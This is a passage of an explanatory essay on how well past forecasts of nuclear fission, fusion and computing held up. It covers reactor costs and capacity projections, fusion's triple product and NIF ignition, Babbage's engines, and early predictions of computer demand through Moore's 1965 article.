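The Cleveland objection turned out to be the important one. Customers pay for the power station and the wires as well as the fuel, so even hydroelectric power, which has no fuel cost, is metered. Enthusiasts had expected cheap electricity because a kilogram of uranium holds far more energy than a kilogram of coal. William Laurence, who covered the speech for the *New York Times*, expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete.

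### Forecasts for the year 2000

The AEC's early forecasts of nuclear capacity were too low. In 1962 it projected that the United States would have 5 gigawatts (roughly the output of five large reactors) by 1970 and 40 GW by 1980, but the country had about 7 GW in 1970 and 52 GW in 1980. The IAEA put worldwide capacity at 0.13 GW in 1960 and expected it to reach 92 GW in 1975, which is a doubling about every nineteen months.

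Forecasters in the early 1970s therefore had a strong growth trend and many reactor orders to support their projections. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) counted 44 reactors with operating licences on 31 March 1974, another 54 under construction and 109 on order, for a total of 197.5 GW. That year its lowest forecast was 230 GW by 1985 and 850 GW by 2000, according to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). In 1975 the agency that took over the AEC's research work cut these figures to 160 GW and 625 GW. A NASA report, *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), cited an estimate that nuclear power would equal or exceed fossil power by 2000.

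The United States had about 80 GW of nuclear capacity in 1985 and 98 GW in 2000. The AEC's lowest forecast for 2000 was almost nine times the actual capacity, and its reduced forecast was still more than six times the actual capacity. Reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2000, while fossil fuels supplied about 70 per cent.

Reactors that were licensed or under construction in March 1974 totalled 78 GW. A forecast that counted only those plants would have been fairly close to actual capacity in 2000. The AEC's lowest forecast required more than 770 GW beyond them, but the country gained only about 20 GW. Reactor orders were an unreliable guide to future capacity because utilities could cancel them.

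### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The reactors themselves worked. In the late 1970s, *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that nuclear plants made up only 9 per cent of US generating capacity but had supplied over half of the increase in US electricity output since 1972.

Utilities needed fewer new power stations than they had expected. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, and at that rate demand would have risen almost sixfold from 1974 to 2000. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to less than 3 per cent a year, and demand roughly doubled. This slowdown would have made the AEC's forecast much too high even if reactors had cost what their builders promised.

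American nuclear plants became far more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that draws on their data, reports that American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

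Construction also took longer. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives 40 to 60 months for American plants completed in the 1960s, and 150 to 200 months for the same types of reactor by the late 1970s. Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on its loans for years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose it borrows the same amount at the end of each of $N$ years, at an interest rate $r$. By the time the plant opens,

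$$\frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{overnight cost}} = \frac{(1+r)^N - 1}{rN}.$$

Interest at 10 per cent adds 22 per cent to the cost of a five-year project and doubles the cost of a fourteen-year project. Interest rates in the United States rose above 10 per cent around 1980, when many of these plants were half built.

Regulation and public opposition contributed to both the cost and the delays, but it is easy to overstate the role of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A reactor there partly melted down in March 1979, twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant that nearly melts down. No one was hurt, but the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* describes a national panic, after which orders for new reactors dwindled to zero.

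Costs had been climbing well before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute reports that they rose by 190 per cent among the 48 reactors begun after 1967 and finished before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* traces early estimates of rising costs to an AEC study of March 1968, before the courts required nuclear plant owners to produce detailed environmental impact statements in the Calvert Cliffs case. Rising electricity prices in the mid-1970s had already led to closer scrutiny of utilities' spending. After the accident, stricter rules raised costs further by adding work to plants already under construction.

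### The dispute over the cost figures

Lovering and colleagues argued that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. The United States was an outlier in their data, and costs rose much less in several other countries. Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank. Its summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, singles out South Korea, where costs fell steadily. A single utility designs, builds and runs all of South Korea's reactors, and the country began by importing large foreign designs instead of developing its own.

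Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected both the measure and the conclusion. They saw no economic basis for comparing reactors without counting interest and construction time, because slow construction is one of the technology's main weaknesses. They also thought the French figures were too low. Lovering's team used an official total of €73 billion for the French programme, whereas Koomey and colleagues got €106 billion after restoring engineering costs the official study left out and adding all the interest the French utility had reported. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Koomey and colleagues also noted that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

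Koomey and colleagues also complained that Lovering's team had not released its data, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download. Koomey and colleagues have the better argument about interest, at least for explaining why utilities stopped buying reactors. Overnight costs are useful for comparing designs, but they leave out the interest that utilities must pay during construction. Lovering's team is more convincing in saying that institutions matter. France, where the state directed the programme, was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000, so fission itself did not prevent a country from relying on it.

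The two sides agree that reactors have no single rate at which costs fall with experience, and this matters more for forecasting than their dispute. Koomey and colleagues attribute it to how reactors are built. Factories make solar panels by the million, so manufacturers get constant practice and can apply each improvement to every later panel. Workers assemble a large reactor on its site, over many years and under local rules, and the next project may have a different crew and design. In the 1970s, forecasters could measure the growth of nuclear capacity precisely, but that growth depended on costs, which were rising.

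### The revival of 2024–2026

American nuclear construction almost stopped for thirty years, and costs were high when it resumed. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after the expected cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion. Two others, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Before they were finished, the Institute for Progress estimated their overnight cost at about $8,000 per kilowatt and expected financing to nearly double it.

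Expectations then rose quickly, mainly because technology companies wanted steady power for data centres. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 and whose owner promised to restart it. The next month, Google signed a contract for small reactors from Kairos Power, the first due by 2030. A year later it backed the restart of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, due in 2029. In May 2025, President Trump set a goal of 400 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the existing amount, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

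None of these contracts was due to deliver electricity before 2027, so in late 2026 they were evidence of demand but not yet of supply. Some add almost no electricity even after they begin. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, which had been running since 1987. The deal may keep an old reactor open, but it does not show that anyone can build a new one at a reasonable price. Neither does restarting a closed plant, because its original builders paid for most of it decades ago.

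The presidential goal would require about 12 GW of new capacity a year for twenty-five years, or roughly eleven reactors a year the size of those at Vogtle. The new buyers are richer than the utilities of the 1970s and seem willing to pay extra for reliable power, which improves the economics but doesn't speed up construction. The order book of 1974 is a good reason to count reactors under construction and heavily discount those that are only planned.

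### Fusion in 1955 and 1958

Fission power became physically possible in the 1940s but then fell short of the economic conditions it needed. Fusion has taken much longer to reach the point where economics matters, because for seventy years the plasma has not performed well enough.

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as in Aston's calculation about hydrogen and helium. The easiest reaction to achieve combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 MeV of energy and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. The hydrogen bomb had released energy this way by the early 1950s, so physicists knew it was possible. They did not yet have a way to do it slowly and without a fission bomb to supply the heat.

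In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. That same month, Strauss called fusion a very long-range prospect. Strauss, who is remembered for a foolish forecast about fission, was more accurate about fusion than Bhabha.

Bhabha's forecast seemed to be coming true early in January 1958, when British scientists announced results from ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory. The machine passed a large electric current through deuterium gas, which gave off neutrons. John Cockcroft, who had split the lithium nucleus with Walton in 1932 and now directed Harwell, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from thermonuclear reactions, meaning reactions caused by the heat of the gas as a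 whole. Within months his own staff found that the neutrons came instead from a small number of nuclei that electric fields in the unstable gas had accelerated into others. Some fusion was taking place, but Rutherford's objection to accelerators applied to it too.

### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, had already worked out in 1955 what a useful fusion reactor would require. The British government declassified his analysis in 1957. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) set it out in modern form in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

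A fusion fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have separated from the nuclei. The neutrons escape and carry away four-fifths of the fusion energy, while the helium nuclei stay behind and heat the plasma. The plasma ignites, meaning that it stays hot without outside help, if this heating at least matches its losses:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,n^2 \langle\sigma v\rangle\, \varepsilon_\alpha \;\geq\; C_B\, n^2 \sqrt{T} + \frac{3nT}{\tau_E}.$$

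The left side is the heat from the helium nuclei in each cubic metre. It depends on the density $n$ of nuclei, how readily they fuse at temperature $T$, written $\langle\sigma v\rangle$, and the energy $\varepsilon_\alpha$ of each helium nucleus. The right side is the energy that the plasma radiates away, where $C_B$ is a constant, and the heat that leaks out. The energy confinement time $\tau_E$ measures how well the plasma holds its heat, and is the time it would take to leak as much energy as its total heat content.

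Density appears as $n^2$ in both the heating and the radiation, so it cancels when the two are compared. This means that there is a minimum temperature for ignition, however dense the plasma is. For deuterium and tritium it is 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees Celsius. (Physicists give plasma temperatures in thousands of electron volts, and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.) Above that temperature, the plasma must also be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough. Multiplying the density, the temperature and the confinement time gives a single figure called the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that ignition requires at least

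$$n\,T\,\tau_E \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21}\ \text{keV s/m}^3$$

at a temperature of 14 keV. An idealised plasma would need about a sixth of this to release as much fusion energy as it absorbs from outside.

ZETA in 1957 had about $10^{20}$ nuclei per cubic metre at 0.09 keV, and it held its heat for a ten-thousandth of a second. Its triple product was therefore

$$10^{20} \times 0.09 \times 10^{-4} = 9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{keV s/m}^3,$$

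about three million times too small. So when British newspapers were celebrating ZETA, Lawson's analysis already implied that a reactor was extremely far away.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the same figures for later machines. T-3, PLT, TFTR and ITER are all tokamaks, a Soviet design that uses strong magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring.

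| Machine | Year | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.54 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
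| ITER, international | 2039 (projected) | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

At the end of the two decades in which Bhabha had predicted controlled fusion, the triple product in the best tokamaks was still roughly a thousand times too low for ignition. But it was rising quickly. From ZETA to TFTR it increased almost 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years. By 1995 it was short of ignition by a factor of less than four, and at the same pace it would have reached ignition before the end of the century.

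They did not, and thirty years later TFTR still held the record for tokamaks. A larger plasma keeps its heat for longer, so the next big improvement required a much larger machine. An international partnership is building that machine, ITER, in southern France, and Wurzel and Hsu report that its timetable has slipped again since their earlier survey. Physicists could use the triple product to measure accurately how far they had to go, but not to predict that the last factor of four would depend on a single enormous construction project. Fusion research had run into some of the same difficulties as nuclear power stations.

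The triple product can also mislead, because a higher value does not always mean more fusion power relative to heating power. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature cannot make up for either, because nuclei fuse readily only within a certain temperature range. TFTR's record came from an exceptionally high temperature, and its fusion power in that experiment was only 16 per cent of the heating power. JET, a European tokamak in England, had a lower triple product in 1997 but produced about 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a tokamak record that also still stood in 2025.

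Some of the early progress was sudden. In 1969 the Soviet T-3 reached a triple product about two hundred times that of Model C, a leading American machine of a different design. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the American results. Throughout these decades, physicists could measure how far they were from ignition, but they did not know in advance which design would bring them closer.

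### What the National Ignition Facility achieved

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran the first experiment to release more fusion energy than went into its fuel target. NIF uses lasers instead of magnetic confinement, firing 192 beams into a small metal can. The can fills with X-rays, which blast away the surface of a fuel capsule inside it, and the rest of the capsule collapses inwards. The fuel stays together for only about a ten-billionth of a second, but it is so dense that many nuclei fuse in that time. NIF's main work is nuclear weapons research, not power generation.

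A target gain above one had been a goal of the project since 2009, according to the AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). The fuel released about 1 per cent of the energy in the laser pulse in 2013 and about 7 per cent in March 2021. In August 2021 a shot released 1.3 megajoules (MJ), or 69 per cent. A forecast based on the previous decade's trend would have missed this increase. The energy released had risen about ninefold since March, although the triple product had hardly changed, because the centre of the fuel had become hot enough to ignite the denser fuel around it. In a similar way, a small rise in the multiplication factor turns a dying chain reaction into a growing one.

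On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a target gain of about 1.5. The Polish plasma institute IFPiLM lists later yields of 5.2 MJ in February 2024, 4.1 MJ that November and a record 8.6 MJ on 7 April 2025. The record shot used 2.08 MJ of laser energy, giving a target gain of 4.13. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target* reports that the laboratory had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

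Target gain leaves out most of the energy that the facility consumes. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 MJ from the electricity grid to deliver about 2 MJ of light, so even the record shot released only about 3 per cent of the energy drawn. NIF uses old and inefficient lasers, and a power station would have better ones. For a station that runs on its own output, Wurzel and Hsu define the engineering gain as the electricity it sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses itself:

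$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_E\,(Q_{\text{sci}} + 1) - 1.$$

Here $Q_{\text{sci}}$ is the target gain, $\eta_E$ is the laser's efficiency and $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ is the station's efficiency in turning heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu suggest typical values of 0.1 for $\eta_E$ and 0.4 for $\eta_{\text{elec}}$. With NIF's record gain of 4.13, the result is $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 5.13 - 1 \approx -0.8$, so the station would generate about a fifth of the electricity it needed to run its laser. It would break even at a target gain of 24. They think a practical laser plant would need a gain of about 100, while a magnetic one, which can heat its fuel more efficiently, would need about 20.

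A laser fusion plant would have to fire between 5 and 20 times a second, and at ten shots a second it would use 864,000 targets a day. The National Ignition Facility took almost three years to achieve ignition ten times. In February 2026 its director reported rising damage to the optics and a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) is replacing obsolete components so that the facility can run into the 2040s.

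Target design can still be improved. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating too early. In the older design, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges caused instabilities that mixed shell material into the fuel. Researchers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually instead. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), says that the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design, and that one of them produced the record 8.6 MJ.

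### Company dates for fusion power

Private companies have set earlier dates than governments. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC to show energy gain, though it will not supply electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give 2027 as SPARC's projected date, which is also later than in their previous survey.

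In 2026 companies reported money, construction and plasma measurements, but no net electricity:

- Inertia Enterprises (2026), which wants to turn NIF's method into a power plant, announced a research partnership with Livermore in April, after raising $450 million. It also licensed nearly 200 of the laboratory's patents.
- Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque in August, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026).
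- General Fusion, a Canadian company that compresses plasma with a collapsing lithium wall, reached 0.72 keV. OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature to 8.4 million°C* gives its next targets as 1 keV and then 10 keV. The results were preliminary, and 0.72 keV is well below the minimum temperature for ignition.
- Fuse claimed the highest neutron yield of any fusion company, $1.27 \times 10^{12}$ in one shot, as reported by Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*.

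Fuse's large neutron count amounts to less than four joules of fusion energy if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction. NIF's record shot released more than two million times as much. Company announcements tend to feature whichever number has improved most, so it helps to convert that number into energy and compare it with the electricity the machine used. Wurzel and Hsu suggest a milestone that is reached when a machine releases as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity from the grid. They call it fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight. NIF's record shot fell short by a factor of about 35.

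They also warn against judging fusion by energy gain alone, because a power plant must be affordable and acceptable to the public as well. Most private companies have chosen methods with weaker measured performance than tokamaks or lasers because they expect these methods to lead to cheaper plants. That may be a sensible bet, since fission reactors worked and their fuel was cheap, but utilities could not afford to keep building them. A fusion plant would also have cheap fuel and a high construction cost, and its owners would pay interest for every year of delay.

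## Computers from Babbage's engines to the home

Early computers, like nuclear reactors, worked but were very expensive. Utilities stopped buying reactors because each one cost too much, but the cost of computers kept falling for decades, which most early forecasters did not allow for.

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, designed mechanical calculators from the early 1820s until his death in 1871, but never completed a full-size one. Heilbroner called his calculator "born too soon", meaning that people understood the principle before anyone could make the parts. Such claims are rarely tested, but the Science Museum in London tested this one by building one of the engines. Doron Swade led the project and described what he learned from it in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*.

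### What a difference engine does

Navigators, bankers and engineers in Babbage's day relied on printed mathematical tables, which were full of mistakes. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner reported that 40 volumes picked at random came with 3,700 acknowledged errors, and that some of the corrections were wrong too. Clerks made mistakes when they calculated and copied figures, and printers made more when they set the type. Babbage wanted a machine that would do the sums and press the results straight into soft metal, ready for printing. Swade's *Automatic Computation* retells the usual account, in which Babbage had the idea in 1821 while he and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two people had calculated separately by hand.

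The engine uses the method of finite differences, which replaces multiplication with repeated addition. For the cubes of the whole numbers, subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences. Subtracting each first difference from the next gives the second differences, and so on.

| $x$ | $x^3$ | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
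| 2 | 8 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |

The third difference is always 6. A machine that holds the numbers 64, 37, 18 and 6 can therefore find the next cube with three additions: $18 + 6 = 24$, then $37 + 24 = 61$, then $64 + 61 = 125$. The same method works for any polynomial. If the highest power is $x^n$, with coefficient $a_n$, and $x$ rises in steps of one, then the $n$th difference is constant:

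$$\Delta^n y = n!\,a_n.$$

For the cubes, this is $3! = 6$. Logarithms are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate them closely over a short stretch of a table. Babbage's later design, Difference Engine No. 2, has eight columns of toothed wheels that hold one value and seven differences, each to 31 digits. Each turn of the handle produces a new value from the previous one, so a correct last entry is good evidence that the earlier ones are correct.

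A difference engine can perform only one task, but the Analytical Engine, which Babbage had conceived by 1834, was a design for a general-purpose computer. It would have added, subtracted, multiplied and divided in whatever order a set of punched cards specified, and its next step could have depended on the result of the last. It would have kept numbers in a "store" and worked on them in a "mill", much as modern computers separate memory from processor. Babbage refined the drawings for decades but made no serious attempt to build the machine at full size.

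### Why Babbage's project stopped

The British government paid for Difference Engine No. 1, which needed about 25,000 parts. In 1832 Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, assembled a section of about 2,000 parts, which still works. The next year Babbage and Clement quarrelled over who should pay for moving the workshop, and construction stopped. By then Clement had made about 12,000 parts. The project cost £17,470, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives at the price of the *John Bull*, built in 1831. The government formally withdrew in 1842, partly on the advice of the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, who called the engine "worthless".

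A year later, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's work, finished a difference engine. They used a wooden frame, hand tools and a primitive lathe, and the machine worked when they showed it to the Swedish Royal Academy. They had two better engines built in the 1850s. Workshops in the 1840s could therefore build a working difference engine, at least on a small scale. Babbage's engines were larger and more sophisticated, so the Swedish machine does not settle whether anyone could have built his.

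The Science Museum began its project in 1985. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the purpose was to find out whether Babbage could have built his engine and whether it would have worked. The Science Museum chose Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849. It does more than his first engine with a third as many parts. Babbage left twenty main drawings, but they did not specify materials or tolerances (how far a part may vary from its intended size). Swade's colleagues measured Clement's surviving parts and found that he could repeat a dimension to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. The museum then adopted a modern standard it was confident a nineteenth-century craftsman could meet.

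Babbage's drawings contained mistakes. The mechanism for carrying a ten from one wheel to the next could not work as drawn, so the engineers reversed some of its parts. Babbage had also left out a way to lock the wheels after setting them. The museum corrected these faults using only techniques available to him. The engineers finished assembling the engine in May 1991, but it jammed repeatedly for months. On 29 November it produced the first hundred values in a table of seventh powers. The calculating part had cost just under £300,000. The museum added the printer in 2002, according to the Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2*. Swade (2023) reports in *Babbage Engine* that the complete machine has 8,000 parts and weighs 5 tonnes.

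The museum showed that the engine's logic was sound, but its evidence that Babbage could have built the engine is weaker because it used modern machine tools. Even parts from computer-controlled machines were not interchangeable, and the engineers had to adjust them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch. Clement could reach the necessary precision, but he would have had to do this kind of fitting thousands of times. Heilbroner was therefore probably wrong that nobody had the skill to make the parts. His claim is stronger if he meant industrial capacity, because no industry of the 1830s could make thousands of precise, identical parts cheaply.

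Money and management explain the 1833 collapse of Babbage's Difference Engine project better than a lack of skill does. When the Science Museum in London set out to build his Difference Engine No. 2, it had learned from his open-ended bills and negotiated a fixed price. Its contractor still went bankrupt in June 1990 and dismissed the two engineers on the project. The museum hired them the next day, whereas Babbage's project never recovered from losing his engineer, Joseph Clement.

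There was also little demand. A printed table can serve every navigator for decades, so a country needs very few machines that make tables. The later Scheutz engines went to an observatory in Albany, New York, and to the British office that registered births and deaths, and no wider market followed. The Analytical Engine might have found more uses, but the museum's success is weak evidence that Babbage could have built such a complicated machine, so "born too soon" may be a fair description of it.

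### Who said that a few computers would be enough

In the 1940s engineers built general-purpose computers with valves, the glass tubes used in radios, instead of Babbage's wheels. Several people who knew these machines well thought a country would need only a handful of them. Many popular versions of their forecasts are unreliable.

The best documented prediction of low demand for computers comes from Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote in 1946 that it was very possible that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems the whole country would send it. He was discussing the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which Alan Turing was designing at the laboratory. *Alan Turing*, an online history, confirms that Turing's employers expected a single national computer.

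In a 1969 lecture, Lord Bowden, who had joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, recalled a forecast that the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree had made to him around 1951. Hartree had more experience than anyone in Britain with earlier calculating machines. He told Bowden that three computers then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations that Britain would ever need, and that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes the passage. Bowden was relying on his memory after eighteen years, but he also said that Hartree used to tell the story against himself, so it is probably true in outline.

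Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, a very large calculator of the 1940s, supposedly said that a few computers would serve the United States or even the world. The number varies from two to about a dozen, depending on the account. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but for a special kind of use. In 1952 Aiken described the belief that half a dozen large machines would meet the country's needs as something people had "originally" thought, an opinion he no longer held.

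In the most famous and least reliable version, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The quotation researcher Fred Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could trace the wording only to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, although the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had attributed a similar estimate to Watson in 1965. A biography published by the IEEE Computer Society calls the line "probably apocryphal".

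According to IBM, someone garbled a remark that Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., made about a single model, the IBM 701, at a shareholders' meeting in April 1953. Staff had taken the plans to about twenty organisations, expecting five orders, and had come back with eighteen. If this is the origin of the quotation, a remark about IBM underestimating demand for one model has been retold as the elder Watson's failure to imagine any demand for computers.

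### What the forecasters counted

Hartree and Darwin were both counting calculations. *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) explains that before 1940 a "computer" was a clerk who used a hand calculating machine to work out wages, actuarial tables and astronomical predictions. The obvious way to estimate demand for electronic computers was to add up this work and divide it by the speed of the new machine.

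The IBM 701, introduced in 1952, shows why the answer was so small. It could do more than 2,000 multiplications and divisions a second, according to an IBM document on Ardent Tool, a website about old IBM machines. If a clerk needed ten seconds for each, one 701 could replace 20,000 clerks while it ran. On this reasoning, three or four machines would easily have been enough for all the scientific arithmetic in Britain.

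The high price seemed to confirm the estimate. IBM rented out the 701 for $12,000 to $18,000 a month and shipped only 19. Hartree's forecast was not far wrong about who could afford a computer in 1951. But by saying "ever", he wrongly assumed that computers would stay expensive and that people would keep wanting the same calculations.

IBM's next important model, the 650, was much cheaper. The Computer History Museum reports that IBM forecast sales of 50, but that at a rent of less than $4,000 a month it became a success, and the company made nearly 2,000. Economists often describe the effect of price with a demand curve of the form

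$$Q = A\,P^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $Q$ is the number of machines people take at price $P$, $A$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly they respond to price. Total spending rises as the price falls whenever $\varepsilon$ is greater than one. Between the 701, at about $15,000, and the 650, at about $4,000, the price fell by a factor of 3.75 and the number of machines rose about a hundredfold. If price were the only difference, $\varepsilon$ would be

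$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(2000/19)}{\ln(15000/4000)} \approx 3.5.$$

The true figure must be lower, because IBM sold the 650 for longer and aimed it at ordinary businesses as well as laboratories. But if it is anywhere near this value, someone who estimated demand at the old price would have badly misjudged the market at the new one.

Price explains only part of the error. IBM presumably knew roughly what it would charge for the 650 when it forecast 50 sales, yet the forecast was too low by a factor of 40. Demand for the 701 was also higher than expected at the original price. *History of Computer Communications*, an online history, records that IBM doubled its proposed rent and customers still paid. Forecasters also missed new uses for computers because they looked for work that people already did by hand.

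Work at Bell Telephone Laboratories shows what they missed. Thomas (1965), in *Computers*, reported that a few years earlier its researchers had done about 90 per cent of their experiments in an actual laboratory and 10 per cent on computers, and predicted that the proportions would probably be reversed before 1970. Space engineers were simulating thousands of flights for every one they attempted. Clerks had never done this work because it would have taken far too long by hand, so a count of existing calculations would not have included it.

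### The people who expected more computers

Turing expected a wider range of uses than his employers did. According to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, his 1945 report on the ACE proposed using it for scientific calculations, logical problems, number theory, weather forecasting and clerical work, though he thought clerical work would require too much input and output. His evidence was a theoretical result from 1936, when he had shown that one machine could carry out any procedure that someone can write down as exact steps. He therefore had no reason to limit a computer to the sums people were already doing.

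He was less reliable on cost and timing. The Centre for Computing History's *Alan Turing proposes the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE* gives his estimate for the project as £11,200, less than the government had spent on Babbage's unfinished engine a century earlier. Nobody built the full machine, only a smaller trial version. Maurice Wilkes, who led the computer project at Cambridge, recalled in *Computers Then and Now* (1967) that the first ambitious machines took much longer to finish than people had expected. Some people in the field in the late 1940s also greatly underestimated how many computers the world would buy.

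Managers at J. Lyons, a British catering company that ran a chain of tea shops, correctly concluded from their own paperwork that a business could use a computer. They knew much less about computers than Hartree but understood what it cost to employ clerks. In 1947 two of them, Thompson and Standingford, planned a trip to the United States and decided to look into electronic calculators for the office while there. They visited Princeton in May. A colleague there told Hartree about their interest, and he wrote to invite them to Cambridge to meet him and Wilkes. By the end of 1951 Lyons was running office work on its own computer, at about the time Hartree was telling Bowden that nobody else would need one.

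### Transistors, integrated circuits and software

Valve computers were expensive to run as well as to build. A valve has a heated filament that uses a lot of power and eventually burns out, and a large computer needed thousands of valves. The Computer History Museum notes that the IBM 701 was unreliable at first, partly because it stored its data in 72 cathode-ray tubes. The transistor, which Bell Laboratories invented in 1947, did the same switching as a valve in a small piece of solid material with no filament. Transistors let companies build smaller computers that used less power and failed less often.

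Someone still had to wire thousands of separate transistors together. The integrated circuit, developed at the end of the 1950s, removed much of this labour by forming many components and their connections on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers print the pattern photographically, so a circuit with a hundred components need not take much more work to make than one with ten. According to Intel's history of the technology, the first customers were mainly military. They valued small size and reliability enough to pay for the expensive early circuits, and this gave manufacturers practice before ordinary companies were ready to buy.

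Software widened the market at the same time. Early programmers wrote detailed instructions for one particular machine. Compilers, which translate formulas and more readable commands into those instructions, let scientists and accountants write their own programs. A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so each new one gave existing owners another use for their computers. As computer prices fell, programmers gained more customers. A forecaster who considered only the falling prices or only the new uses would have underestimated the growth they produced together.

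The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Forecasters in 1950 had only a few years of data from after that break.

### Moore's forecast of 1965

By 1965 there was a trend to work from, and Gordon Moore (1965) used it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* to predict how many components manufacturers would put on a chip ten years later. Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later helped to found Intel. His argument was about cost, although his forecast is often remembered as a claim that chips would become more powerful.

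Moore observed that at any time there is a cheapest number of components to put on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging over more of them, but it also makes a fatal flaw more likely. A simple model, which is not in his article, shows how this works. Suppose that a chip costs $K$ to make and that a chip with $n$ components works with probability $e^{-n/m}$, where $m$ is larger for a cleaner manufacturing process. The cost of each working component is then

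$$c(n) = \frac{K}{n}\,e^{\,n/m},$$

which is lowest at $n = m$, where it equals $Ke/m$. If engineers improve the process enough to double $m$, the cheapest chip has twice as many components and each one costs half as much. This is why complexity and cheapness rose together.

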